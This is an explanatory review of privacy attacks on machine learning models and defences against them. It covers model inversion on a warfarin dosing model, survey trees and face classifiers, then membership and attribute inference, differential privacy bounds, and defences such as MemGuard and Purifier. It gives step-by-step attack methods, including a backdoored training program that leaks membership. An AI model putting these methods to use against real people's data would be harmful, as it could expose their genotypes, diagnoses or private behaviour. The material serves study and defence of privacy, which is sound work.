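They used the records of an international consortium that had collected data at 21 sites in nine countries. These records were public, without names, and stood in for the many similar datasets that hospitals keep private. The researchers trained a model on 2,644 patients and set aside 853 others for comparison. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed coefficient and adds the results:

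predicted dose = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The inputs x₁ to x_d are the patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and genotypes. Training determines the coefficients w₁ to w_d and the constant b.

The attacker can run the model and knows the target's stable dose, along with some or all of the target's age, race, height and weight. In a stronger version, the attacker knows everything in the record except the genotype. The attacker also has two kinds of statistics that medical papers often publish: how common each value of each attribute is among the patients (the marginals, or priors), and how large the model's errors tend to be. Doctors found the stable dose through blood tests, not from the model, and someone could read it off a pill bottle. The attacker uses the model to link that dose to the target's genes.

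The attack has four steps:

1. List every possible record that fits the known facts, filling each unknown field with every value it can take.
2. Run each of these records through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are, multiplied by the probability that a patient with this predicted dose turns out to need the dose the target really takes.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

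In symbols, the total for genotype g is

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

where the sum runs over all the listed records x that have genotype g. The target's real dose is y, the model's prediction is f(x), and each p is the share of patients with that value. The function π comes from the error statistics. For a linear regression it is a bell curve centred on the predicted dose, so records whose prediction is far from the real dose count for very little. If the model never made mistakes, the attacker could simply discard every record whose predicted dose differed from y.

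A simplified example shows how knowing the dose can change an attacker's best guess of the genotype. Suppose 40% of patients have genotype A and the other 60% have genotype B. The attacker knows that the target takes 3 mg a day and knows everything else about the target except the genotype. According to the model and its error statistics, the probability that a patient like this would need 3 mg is 0.5 with genotype A and 0.1 with genotype B.

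A: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
B: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
Probability of A = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06) ≈ 0.77

Without the model, the attacker would guess B and be right 60% of the time. With it, the attacker guesses A for this patient and has a 77% chance of being right. The dose has to be strong evidence to change the guess. If the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, both weights would be 0.12, and the attacker would have no reason to prefer either type.

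Multiplying the marginal probabilities together treats the attributes as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues show that this is the least biased assumption for an attacker who has only the marginals, and that under it no other method makes fewer mistakes on average. The attack can still do badly when the attributes are in fact closely related.

### How well the attack worked

A patient has one of three combinations of VKORC1 variants. An attacker who always guessed the most common one would be right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. The attack's accuracy came within about 5 percentage points of that of a model the researchers trained specifically to predict the gene from the same data. The 36% baseline is weak because it ignores what a patient's race alone suggests about the gene. Later researchers compared such attacks with better guesses based on population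 statistics.

The attack failed on the other gene, CYP2C9. Always guessing the most common form is right for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model did better. The toy case helps explain why. When one form is this common, the attacker should guess a rarer form only if the dose is more than three times as likely under that form, even if only one rarer form exists.

Patients whose records were used to train the model were somewhat more exposed. For VKORC1, the attack was 3 points more accurate on them than on the 853 patients set aside, according to the paper's detailed results (the introduction says 4). On a second measure, which gives more credit for identifying rare genotypes, the difference was 4 points. When the researchers split the data in 100 other ways, training patients were still more exposed on average. But most of the 22-point gain applied equally to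 patients outside the training data.

### Differential privacy and the risk to patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then tried differential privacy, which limits how much one patient's record can affect the result. They knew that the definition does not explicitly guarantee protection for attributes, but other researchers had proposed it for protecting diagnoses and similar facts. They tested two methods. One adds noise to the function that the regression minimises. The other counts how many patients share each combination of values, adds noise to the counts and releases an artificial dataset based on the noisy counts, which anyone can use to train a model. For each method, they produced 100 versions at each of five privacy budgets, from 0.25 to 100.

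With noisy regression at an ε of 1, the attack beat the VKORC1 baseline by only about 5 percentage points and did no better on training patients than on others. At an ε of 5, training patients were again more exposed, and by an ε of 20 the attack worked almost as well as on the ordinary model. The artificial datasets leaked more, allowing an attacker to guess VKORC1 with up to about 63% accuracy, and the guesses were more accurate for training patients at every ε.

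To test how the noise would affect patients, the researchers simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 and simulated each patient's treatment with three different starting doses: the standard 10 mg, the dose suggested by the ordinary model, and the dose suggested by a private model. They used a model of the body's response to warfarin to simulate 90 days of treatment, with regular blood tests and dose adjustments. They took the risk of stroke, bleeding and death at each level of clotting from published medical figures.

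At privacy budgets of 5 or less, the private models generally did worse than the standard dose, with a risk of death up to 1.26 times as high. They reduced the risk only at budgets of 20 or more. A budget of 20 allows one patient's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of 485 million, so it guarantees almost no privacy. The standard dose doesn't depend on anyone's genes, so it reveals nothing about them. A hospital that wanted to protect its patients' genotypes would have done better to give the standard dose than to use one of these private models. Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that where accuracy and privacy conflict this sharply, restricting access to the model may be the best answer.

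The trial was a simulation that tested two methods from the early 2010s on one drug, so it does not show that differential privacy must harm patients. A better method appeared the following year.

### Survey answers and faces

The warfarin attack used only the model's prediction, but many commercial services also return a confidence score. In 2015, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, examined what these scores add to an attack.

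One attack targeted two decision trees on BigML, a service where customers can publish models for others to use. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions until each person reaches an endpoint, which gives the prediction. One tree was built from a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight on how Americans like their steak, which also included a question about whether people had ever cheated on their partner. The other was built from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US residents, and used questions about happiness in marriage and watching X-rated films in the past year. The attacker knew a person's other answers and tried to infer the answer about cheating or X-rated films.

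The owner of a BigML tree could allow others to download it. The downloaded file listed how many survey respondents had reached each endpoint, the information needed to calculate a confidence score. An attacker could use these counts to estimate which combinations of answers respondents gave. The researchers compared this attack with a version of the warfarin attack that had no counts.

| Sensitive answer | Attacker's information | Positive predictive value | True positive rate |
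|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a partner | Predictions | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Cheated on a partner | Predictions and counts | 100% | 21.1% |
| Watched an X-rated film | Predictions | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Watched an X-rated film | Predictions and counts | 100% | 0.7% |

The steak data covered 332 people, of whom about 57 admitted cheating. With the counts, the attacker identified about 12 of them and accused nobody wrongly. In the larger survey, the attacker identified only about 20 people out of some 2,900, again without a false accusation. For that survey, the paper gives an overall accuracy of 80.3% for the attack and 82.0% for always guessing "no". This is puzzling, because an attacker who makes no false accusations should be at least as accurate as one who always guesses "no". The paper may count people for whom the attack returned no answer as errors.

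Being in the training data affected the attack's results much more here than in the warfarin study. The researchers trained new trees on random halves of the respondents and ran the attack on both halves. The positive predictive value was up to 70% higher for people whose answers had trained the tree. This is probably because a linear regression reduces thousands of patients to a few coefficients, whereas a tree can have an endpoint that only a few people reach, and the counts show how many.

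Face recognition required a different method because an attacker cannot list every possible photograph. The researchers trained three neural networks on pictures of 40 people. The attacker knows only a person's name, which is one of the network's labels. In this method, which is model inversion in the narrower sense, the attacker starts with a blank image and adjusts the pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that most increases the network's confidence that the picture shows that person.

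Fredrikson and colleagues tested the reconstructed faces by paying online workers to match each one to one of five photographs or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest network, workers were right about 75% of the time, and when the person was present they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. Workers did worse with the blurrier faces from the two more complex networks, but still at least twice as well as chance.

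An attacker who could download the simplest network needed 1.4 seconds per face. An attacker with only black-box access had to find by trial which way to change the image, using roughly two queries per pixel, or about 20,000 queries for each step. The black-box attack took about a minute for the simplest network and would have taken 50 to 80 days for each of the other two. It also depended on precise confidence scores, and rounding them was the first defence the researchers tried.

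### The objection that the attacks exploit population correlations

Some of the people who had developed differential privacy doubted that the warfarin attack was a privacy breach. Adam Smith had written the 2006 definition with Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kobbi Nissim. In *The Privacy of Secured Computations*, a lecture to cryptographers, Smith (2015) listed model inversion among what he called correlation attacks, in which someone learns about a person by learning about the population. Such an attack doesn't depend on whose records the researchers used, because, in Smith's words, "any representative data for population will do". A warfarin formula from an entirely different group of patients would have revealed the target's genotype about as well, so refusing to take part in the study would have made little difference to the target's privacy.

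Smith added that correlation attacks are impossible to prevent, as Dwork's 2006 proof had shown, and that differential privacy does not rule them out.

McSherry developed the argument in a June 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. He distinguished secrets that people can keep by withholding their data from facts that others can infer about them without it. Differential privacy protects the secrets. On this view, the patient's genotype is one of the inferable facts once the dose is known, because the link between the gene and the dose is a medical finding.

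The objection is convincing for warfarin, where dozens of papers had already described the link. It is weaker, as Jayaraman and Evans later argued, when the attacker could learn the correlation only from the model. It also doesn't reduce the harm to the patient, who may lose a job or an insurance policy however the attacker learned the fact. Smith ended the lecture by asking how people should think about correlation attacks.

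The objection also suggests a way to measure how much of an inference does come from the training data. In *Privacy in the Year 2027*, a set of 2017 slides that recommends McSherry's post, Shmatikov defines a privacy breach as the difference between what a model reveals about people in its training data and what it reveals about anyone else, and calls the rest science.

By this measure, the early attacks differ greatly. In the warfarin study, roughly 19 of the 22 points came from the population correlation and 3 from a breach. The breach was small, but Fredrikson and colleagues found it consistently, so the population correlation cannot explain the whole result. The gap was large for the decision trees. The attack on recommender systems is entirely a breach, because it fails completely on people outside the database. The face reconstruction attack is hard to measure this way because the network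 has labels only for people it was trained on, but studying other people's faces would not have produced a likeness of the person targeted.

If the objection is right, differential privacy should close the gap between training patients and others but leave the correlation intact. The 2014 results seemed to contradict this, because the attack did poorly on everybody at small privacy budgets. The noise had made those models so inaccurate that neither a doctor nor an attacker could learn much from them. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, then found a better way to train private models. They ran the regression as usual and added noise to the finished coefficients. On the same warfarin data, their models remained accurate even at a privacy budget (ε) of 0.1.

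These more accurate private models were also easier to invert than the earlier ones. A model that predicts the dose well from the genes must preserve the link between them, and the attacker uses that link to infer the genes from the dose. At ε = 0.1, one patient's record can change the probability of any result by only about 10%, so patients who had stayed out of the study would have been almost as exposed as those who took part.

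## Membership inference and how it differs from attribute inference, 2017 to 2025

Comparing patients inside and outside the training data showed researchers how much of the warfarin leak came from taking part in the study. The goal of a membership inference attack is to tell these two groups apart.

In 2017 Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov demonstrated a membership inference attack on commercial services that train models for their customers. A model tends to be more confident about its training records than about new ones, but the attacker doesn't know what that difference looks like in the model under attack. Shokri and colleagues therefore built shadow models, which imitated the real model and whose training records they knew. They trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' confidence vectors for training records from their vectors for other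 records, then applied it to the real model's answer for the target's record to infer whether that record was in the training data.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) followed within months and described an attack that takes far less computation. It needs only one query and the model's average error on its training data, which developers often publish. The attack classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is no larger than that average. Yeom and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, with equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the training data. On pictures in 100 categories, 87% of those it classified as training data actually were, compared with over 99% for the shadow-model attack. On handwritten digits, neither attack did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

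### Two games

Yeom and colleagues also defined membership inference and attribute inference as games so that the two could be compared. In both games, a referee trains a model on records drawn at random from a population, then tosses a coin out of the attacker's sight. If it lands heads, the referee picks a person from the training records. If it lands tails, the referee picks a person from the population at large.

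| | Membership game | Attribute game |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | The person's complete record | The record without the sensitive value |
| What is hidden | Whether the person came from the training records | The sensitive value, and where the person came from |
| What the attacker must do | Answer "member" or "non-member" | Name the sensitive value |
| Advantage | Pr["member", for a training record] − Pr["member", for a person from the population] | Pr[right value, for a training record] − Pr[right value, for a person from the population] |

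In both games the attacker can query the model and knows the number of training records and the statistics of the population. The membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and close to 1 for an attacker who is always right.

The attribute advantage can be zero even if the attacker is usually right. If an attacker can infer diabetes from a list of medicines for 90% of training patients and 90% of everyone else, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. Like Shmatikov's measure of a breach, the attribute advantage excludes accuracy that comes from patterns in the population. The warfarin attack on the gene VKORC1 has an advantage of only about 0.03.

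Yeom and colleagues also offered an alternative definition, which compares the attack with the best guess an attacker could make without the model. This comes closer to Jayaraman and Evans's view that a model creates a privacy risk when an attacker can learn a correlation from it. They did not adopt this definition because it would rate a more accurate model as leaking more, even if the model treated patients in the training data the same as everyone else.

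Real attackers rarely know the population as well as the attackers in the games do. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, such as estimating an average, any successful membership attack needs many more samples from the population than the model had training records. An insurer with a few hundred patient records may therefore fail where the attacker in the game succeeds.

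### Overfitting and influence

A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Yeom and colleagues proved that this gap is enough for a membership attack. Suppose a model predicts the right label for 95% of its training records and 80% of new ones. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model's prediction is right will give that answer for 95% of members and 80% of non-members. The attacker's advantage, which is the difference between these two rates, is 0.15, the same as the gap in accuracy.

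Membership can also leak from a model that hardly overfits. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a malicious training program. For each training record, the program adds three copies, each scrambled with a secret key and given a label that also depends on the key. An accomplice who has the keys scrambles a target's record in the same way and checks whether the model returns the expected labels. With large enough networks, the accomplice reached an advantage of at least 0.9 on all three image collections tested, while the models lost between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. A hospital that bought such a program would probably not detect the leak by measuring its model's performance.

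Attribute inference depends on overfitting and also on influence, meaning how much the model's output changes with the sensitive value. In the simplest form of the warfarin attack, with two equally common genotypes, the attacker chooses the one whose predicted dose is closer to the patient's real dose. If the two predictions differ by τ, the attacker goes wrong only when the model's error is more than τ/2 in the direction of the other prediction. For errors that follow a bell curve, Yeom and colleagues derive

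advantage = ½ × [erf(τ / (2√2 σ_S)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σ_D))]

Here σ_S is the standard deviation of the model's errors on training patients, and σ_D is the same figure for the population. Each erf term is the probability that an error is smaller than τ/2. The table applies the formula to invented doses.

| Effect of genotype on predicted dose (τ) | Error on training patients (σ_S) | Error on others (σ_D) | Attacker right about training patients | Attacker right about others | Advantage |
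|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 1 mg | 2 mg | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 mg | 1 mg | 2 mg | 84% | 69% | 0.15 |
| 8 mg | 1 mg | 2 mg | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 4 mg | 1 mg | 1 mg | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The last row describes a model that does not overfit. The genotype changes the predicted dose by four times the usual error, so anyone who knows a patient's real dose can work out the genotype. The attack works equally well whether or not the patient was in the training data, so the advantage is zero. Regularisation, the usual family of methods for reducing overfitting, would not help unless it also weakened the link between genotype and dose, which would make the predictions worse.

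### Turning one attack into the other

Yeom and colleagues showed that each attack can be built from the other. To test membership with an attribute attack, an attacker takes the complete record, hides the diagnosis and uses the attack to guess it. If the guess is right, the attacker answers "member". The membership advantage of this test equals the attribute advantage of the attack it uses. A model that exposes the attributes of its training records more than those of other people must therefore expose membership too.

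In the other direction, using a membership test to infer an attribute loses some of the attacker's advantage. Suppose the attacker has a membership test and a record with the diagnosis missing. The attacker picks one of the m possible values at random, fills it in and runs the test. If the result is "member", the attacker answers with that value, and otherwise gives no answer. The attribute advantage of this attack is the membership advantage divided by m, so for a yes-or-no diagnosis it is half the membership advantage.

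A better version of the attack tries every possible value of the attribute and, if several pass the test, guesses the most common of them. Yeom and colleagues ran this version on the warfarin data, and it inferred genotypes more successfully than the original attack when the model was badly overfitted. With a model of Netflix ratings, none of their attribute attacks could reliably infer whether someone had watched a particular film.

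### Why a near copy looks like a member

Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that classifiers open to membership inference often do not reveal sensitive attributes. A membership test usually has to separate a training record from the records of unrelated people, which differ from it in many ways. Inferring a diagnosis is harder because the test has to separate the record from a copy that differs only in the diagnosis.

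Suppose a membership test accepts 80% of training records, 78% of copies with the diagnosis changed, and 30% of strangers' records. All three figures are invented. As a membership test it does well, with an advantage of 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. An attacker who wants to know whether Maria, a former patient in the training data, has diabetes runs the test on both versions of her record and chooses the one that passes, or tosses a coin if both or neither do. The attacker is right with probability

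½ + ½ × (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.51

which is hardly better than tossing a coin from the start.

The attack that fills in one value at random would get a much better score on the same figures. It names the right diagnosis for 40% of training patients (half of 80%) and for 15% of strangers (half of 30%), so its attribute advantage is 0.25. But it also names the wrong diagnosis for 39% of training patients, so when it gives an answer about Maria, it is right 50.6% of the time. Nearly all its advantage comes from giving no answer about strangers. Yeom and colleagues knew that an attacker could score higher under their definition by deliberately doing badly on people who seem to be outside the training data. They replied that such an attacker must at least have inferred membership. That is true, but inferring Maria's membership would not tell an insurer her diagnosis.

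Zhao and colleagues define strong membership inference as the ability to tell a training record from a near copy. They proved that an attacker cannot gain an attribute advantage without this ability if the near copies are about as plausible as the original. Near copies of medical records may not meet this condition. If a diabetic patient's record is copied with the insulin but without the diabetes, the copy is implausible, and an attacker could reject it without consulting the model.

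Zhao and colleagues then tested five membership attacks on records of places people had visited, shopping records and images. They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Against neural networks, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97. They were lowest for models with only two labels, such as a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted. When the researchers replaced the outside records with near copies of training records, the scores fell towards 0.5. On the location data, one attack scored 0.7 on copies with ten of 467 entries changed, but close to 0.5 on copies with one to three changed. Training the attacks on near copies did not solve this problem.

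Attribute inference failed, as this would predict. The researchers hid the 15 most informative yes-or-no entries of each location or shopping record, tried every combination of values and chose the one that looked most like a training record. The advantage never exceeded 0.007. Hiding a single entry made the task only slightly easier, and more overfitting made almost no difference.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the warfarin results to the kind of answer the attacker knows. The warfarin attacker knows the patient's exact dose, which can distinguish between genotypes, whereas the attacker of a classifier knows only the record's class. Zhao and colleagues tested only attribute attacks built on membership tests. Later researchers developed other kinds and compared them with imputation.

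The attacks did better when Zhao and colleagues relaxed the goal to approximate attribute inference, where the attacker succeeds if the guessed values are close enough to the real ones. For 15 hidden yes-or-no entries, the attacker must get at least eight right, which a random guesser manages half the time. The advantage reached 0.16 on the location data and 0.13 on shopping records with 100 classes. It also grew with overfitting. When the researchers cut the shopping dataset from 200,000 records to 20,000, the gap between training and test accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.37, and the advantage of the attack they tested rose from 0.03 to 0.12. An attacker can use such a model to build a rough profile of someone, but cannot tell which guesses are right.

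*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found that these attacks may be better at showing that the training data included someone from a small group of similar people than at identifying which one.

In *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a problem between membership inference and attribute inference. Their attacker knows only part of a record and tries to determine whether any training record contains that combination of values. The attack fills in the missing values to minimize the model's error, then checks how natural the completed record looks, since it usually looks more natural if the known part came from a training record. With 40% of the values missing, the attack had an AUC of about 0.6 on one image dataset and one tabular dataset. It needs white-box access, so a hospital that releases only predictions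 would not be exposed to it.

### Hiding a record and hiding a value

Differential privacy limits both membership and attribute inference. Yeom and colleagues proved that the membership advantage against an ε-differentially private model is at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.11 when ε is 0.1. The attribute advantage has the same limit, because an attribute attack can serve as a membership test with the same advantage. For ε above 0.69, the limit gives no guarantee because it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage.

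The proof assumes a version of differential privacy, called substitute adjacency, that compares two databases in which one person has different records. Most software for private training uses add/remove adjacency, which compares a database that includes a person's record with one that leaves it out. Add/remove adjacency fits the membership question of whether Maria's record was in the data. Substitute adjacency fits attribute inference, as when an insurer already knows her record was in the data and wants to learn whether she has diabetes. Both databases then contain her record, with diabetes marked "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

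Getting from one of these databases to the other takes two steps under add/remove adjacency: removing the record that says "yes" and adding the one that says "no". Each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so together they can change it by

e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε)

A model with an epsilon of 1 for the presence of a record is guaranteed only an epsilon of 2 for a value in that record. The factor by which the probability of any output may change rises from 2.7 to 7.4. If the epsilon for presence is 4, the factor rises from 55 to about 3,000.

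The same correction applies to the insurer who estimates a 10% chance that Maria has diabetes. If an ε of 0.5 covers only the presence of her record, one answer could raise that estimate to as much as 23.2%, rather than 15.5%.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference shows up in trained models. They used the standard private training method, which limits how much each record can change the model at every step and adds noise. Removing a record only removes its effect, but replacing it with one chosen to have the opposite effect also moves the model the other way, which is easier to detect. In one leakage test, they fine-tuned 2,500 copies of an image classifier on 500 pictures. Half the copies had a target picture in their training data, and the other half had a substitute. They then tried to tell from each model which of the two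 pictures it had been trained on.

The measured leakage was higher than the add/remove epsilon allowed, but stayed within the epsilon calculated for substitution. The same happened with a text classifier. For a network trained from scratch on shopping records, substitute records did not push the leakage above the add/remove epsilon. The leakage exceeded it only when the attacker could tamper directly with the training updates.

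These tests are deliberately severe, since the attacker designs the substitute and knows how the model was trained. An insurer studying an ordinary patient would probably learn much less. But a hospital that promises to protect diagnoses should still report the epsilon for a changed value. Under the basic definition, doubling the add/remove epsilon is always safe, but Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating epsilon for the particular training method, which usually gives a tighter result. Under the relaxed definition, the doubling rule also multiplies δ, the probability of failure, by 1 + e^ε.

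### Whether membership harms anyone

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argue that membership attacks do not measure privacy loss in any meaningful way. The usual experiment randomly selects some people from a group for the training data and asks an attacker to identify them. In their view, being part of a random selection is not a secret worth protecting, even when the model is trained only on people with lung cancer. The experiment draws its non-members from the same population, so everyone in it has lung cancer, and an attacker who identifies the members learns nothing new about their health.

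The argument is right about the experiment but does not cover an attacker who starts from a wider population. For example, an insurer that finds a man's record in that model's training data learns his diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, is sceptical about most privacy attacks but accepts this case, and notes that membership can reveal the disease even if the data have no field for it. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, add the examples of HIV and addiction treatment. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, points out that membership is sometimes already common knowledge, as with a national census, and so is not secret.

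To measure the risk to a disease cohort, researchers would have to test how often the attack wrongly identifies people without the disease as members. The usual experiments do not include such people, so their results could overstate or understate the risk.

Domingo-Ferrer's second objection is that an attacker usually knows only a few facts about a person, so a matching training record may belong to someone else who shares them. The attacker can rule this out only if the data cover the whole population, and then membership is obvious without an attack. This shows that the attacker can rarely be certain, but an insurer setting a premium does not need certainty. If everyone who matches those facts has a disease, the insurer can infer that the person has it too, whoever the record belongs to.

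Reliability is a stronger reason for doubt. Jebreel and colleagues point out that most people are not in any given training set, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. They require an attack to have a positive predictive value of at least 95% when one person in ten is a member. The attack must also work on an accurate model that does not overfit much, and use a reasonable amount of computation. They conclude that existing attacks do not meet all these conditions on realistic data. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) adds that different attacks often disagree about which records are members, even when their overall scores are similar.

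The training data for the hospital's readmission model include patients with every kind of illness, so proof of Maria's membership would reveal little beyond a hospital stay. A test of attribute inference is more relevant for this model. A good result on a membership test would not show how much an insurer could learn about her diabetes from patterns that hold for everyone.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants to learn | Reported result | What differential privacy must hide |
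|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether it was in the training data | AUC from about 0.5 to 0.97 on neural networks (Zhao and colleagues) | The presence of a record |
| Membership inference with partial features | Part of a record | Whether any training record contains it | AUC about 0.6 with 40% missing and white-box access (Wang and colleagues) | The presence of a record |
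| Exact attribute inference | A record with values missing | The missing values | Advantage below 0.01 on classifiers (Zhao and colleagues), but sizeable on overfitted warfarin models (Yeom and colleagues) | A changed value |
| Approximate attribute inference | A record with values missing | Values close to the missing ones | Advantage up to 0.16 on classifiers (Zhao and colleagues) | A changed value |

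## Hiding and distorting confidence scores, 2015 to 2025

Most attacks on classifiers rely on small differences between confidence scores. A provider can try to stop these attacks by changing the model's answers before releasing them, which is called output perturbation. It requires no retraining, and most versions do not change the predicted label. Many of these defences have no mathematical guarantee, so the evidence for each one depends on the strength of the attacks researchers have tested it against.

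### Rounding, top scores and bare labels

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested rounding confidence scores as a defense against their own face reconstruction attack. An attacker with black-box access has to measure how the confidence changes when the picture is altered slightly, and coarse rounding hides most of these changes. When they rounded the scores to the nearest 0.1, the attack produced only an empty image. Rounding does not help against someone who has downloaded the network and can calculate exact scores.

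A service can also publish only its highest few scores, but this does little to prevent membership inference. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which the top one or three scores were enough for an effective attack. The service still publishes the top score, which tends to be unusually high for training records when the model is overfitted.

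The strictest option is to return the label alone. A hospital that did this would tell a doctor that a patient was at "high risk" of readmission without saying whether the probability was 51% or 99%. Even so, an attacker can still use Yeom and colleagues' rule of answering "member" whenever the label is right. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the "gap attack". If half the records tested are members, its accuracy is

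½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

When a model predicts correctly on all its training records and 84.4% of new ones, this attacker has an accuracy of 57.8%, even if the service reveals nothing else.

### MemGuard: noise designed to fool an attacker

Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) designed *MemGuard* to defeat membership inference without withholding confidence scores. The attacker usually trains a classifier that takes confidence vectors as input, as Shokri and colleagues did. MemGuard makes small, carefully chosen changes to these vectors that can cause the attacker's classifier to make mistakes. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples.

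The defender doesn't have that classifier, so the defender trains a stand-in. Its training data are the confidence vectors that the protected model produces for its own training records and for other records. Jia and colleagues rely on the fact that a change that fools one classifier often fools another. For each query, the system takes four steps:

1. It calculates the true confidence vector and runs the stand-in on it to get a probability of membership. If this is exactly 0.5, the system releases the true vector.
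2. Otherwise it searches for the smallest change that brings the stand-in's output to about 0.5. The label with the highest score must stay the same, no score may be negative, and the scores must still add up to 1.
3. It measures the change by adding up how far each score has moved, which gives a distortion between 0 and 2. If this is within a budget set by the provider, the system makes the change. If not, it makes the change with a probability of budget divided by distortion, so that the average stays within the budget.
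4. It bases that random choice on a code calculated from a rounded version of the query, so the same query always gets the same answer.

The target is 0.5 because an attacker who knew the system always produced the wrong answer could reverse it. The fourth step stops an attacker from getting both the true and the altered vector by repeating a query.

Suppose a model gives a patient scores of 0.90 for high risk, 0.06 for medium and 0.04 for low, and the smallest suitable change produces 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The distortion is 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.11 = 0.60. With a budget of 0.3, the system makes this change with probability 0.5. The label is "high risk" either way, but the doctor may see a score of 60% instead of the model's original 90%.

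Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on three heavily overfitted models. For the model trained on places people had visited, the attacks were right 65% to 81% of the time without the defence, compared with 50% for guessing. With an average distortion of about 0.8, the accuracy of every attack fell to 50%. That distortion moves 40 percentage points of probability from some labels to others, so the published scores were a poor guide to the model's real confidence. An older defence that combines several models also reduced an attack to 50% on these data, but it changed the label for 56% of records.

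### Purification and Purifier

Prediction purification, a method from Yang, Shao and colleagues, makes confidence vectors more alike. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The defender trains the autoencoder only on confidence vectors for records outside the protected model's training data. When the autoencoder reconstructs the vector for a training record, the result resembles the vectors for those other records. The method reduced the accuracy of membership attacks by up to 15% and made the error in inputs reconstructed by attackers up to four times as large. The protected model lost less than 0.4% of its accuracy.

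Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Purifier*, extended the idea to labels. Their system adds noise inside the autoencoder and includes a "label swapper", which picks some of the training records and always returns the second most likely label for them. The share it picks is

(training accuracy − test accuracy) / training accuracy

One face-recognition model correctly classified 100% of its training photographs and 77.7% of new ones, so the method swapped the labels it returned for 22% of the training photographs. After the swaps, the model's accuracy on the training photographs was 77.6%, and the accuracy of the gap attack fell from 61% to 50%. Accuracy on new photographs hardly changed. The added errors affect people in the training data. A hospital that used this method would give some former patients a deliberately altered risk label whenever a doctor entered the same record again.

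The researchers also compared Purifier with other defences on a model trained on shopping records. The third column of the table gives the accuracy of a neural-network attack that uses the scores and the record's true label.

| Defence | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack using scores and true label | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 70.4% | 57.8% |
| MemGuard | 84.4% | 62.3% | 57.8% |
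| Random noise | 84.4% | 60.1% | 57.8% |
| Label only | 84.4% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Purifier | 83.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

Withholding the scores protected the training records better than MemGuard did. The first three defences do not change labels, so none of them affected the gap attack.

### Replacing every score

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, proposed replacing the real scores. For each query, their system also runs the model on a random input, such as an image of random pixels, which usually produces low confidence. It then releases the random input's scores, arranged in the order of the real ones. If the real scores are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the random input's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the user receives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The user can still see how the model ranked the labels, but the sizes of the scores no longer mean anything, so a yes-or-no prediction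 reveals only the label.

Replacement adds less than 0.4 milliseconds to a query, whereas MemGuard's search adds more than 300. The full defence, HAMP, also trains the model to be less confident about its training records. Chen and Pattabiraman tested the defences on five datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the strongest attack found an average of 13.5% of the training records without a defence, 6.7% with MemGuard and 0.8% with HAMP. HAMP lowered the models' accuracy by about half a percentage point.

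The changes to training provided most of the protection. On the shopping records, replacing the scores of an ordinary model reduced the share of training records found from 14.4% to 8.5%. The training changes alone reduced it to 1.9%, and the two together reduced it to 0.4%.

### Attackers who know the defence

MemGuard's early results had looked much better than this because four of the six attacks in the original tests took no account of the defence and the other two did not make full use of how it worked, as Song and Mittal (2020) explain in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. They argue that a fair test must let the attacker choose an attack after seeing the defence. Their attacker runs the defence on shadow models and learns from the altered answers. They also replaced neural-network attackers with simple rules, such as answering "member" if the score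 for the correct label is above that label's threshold.

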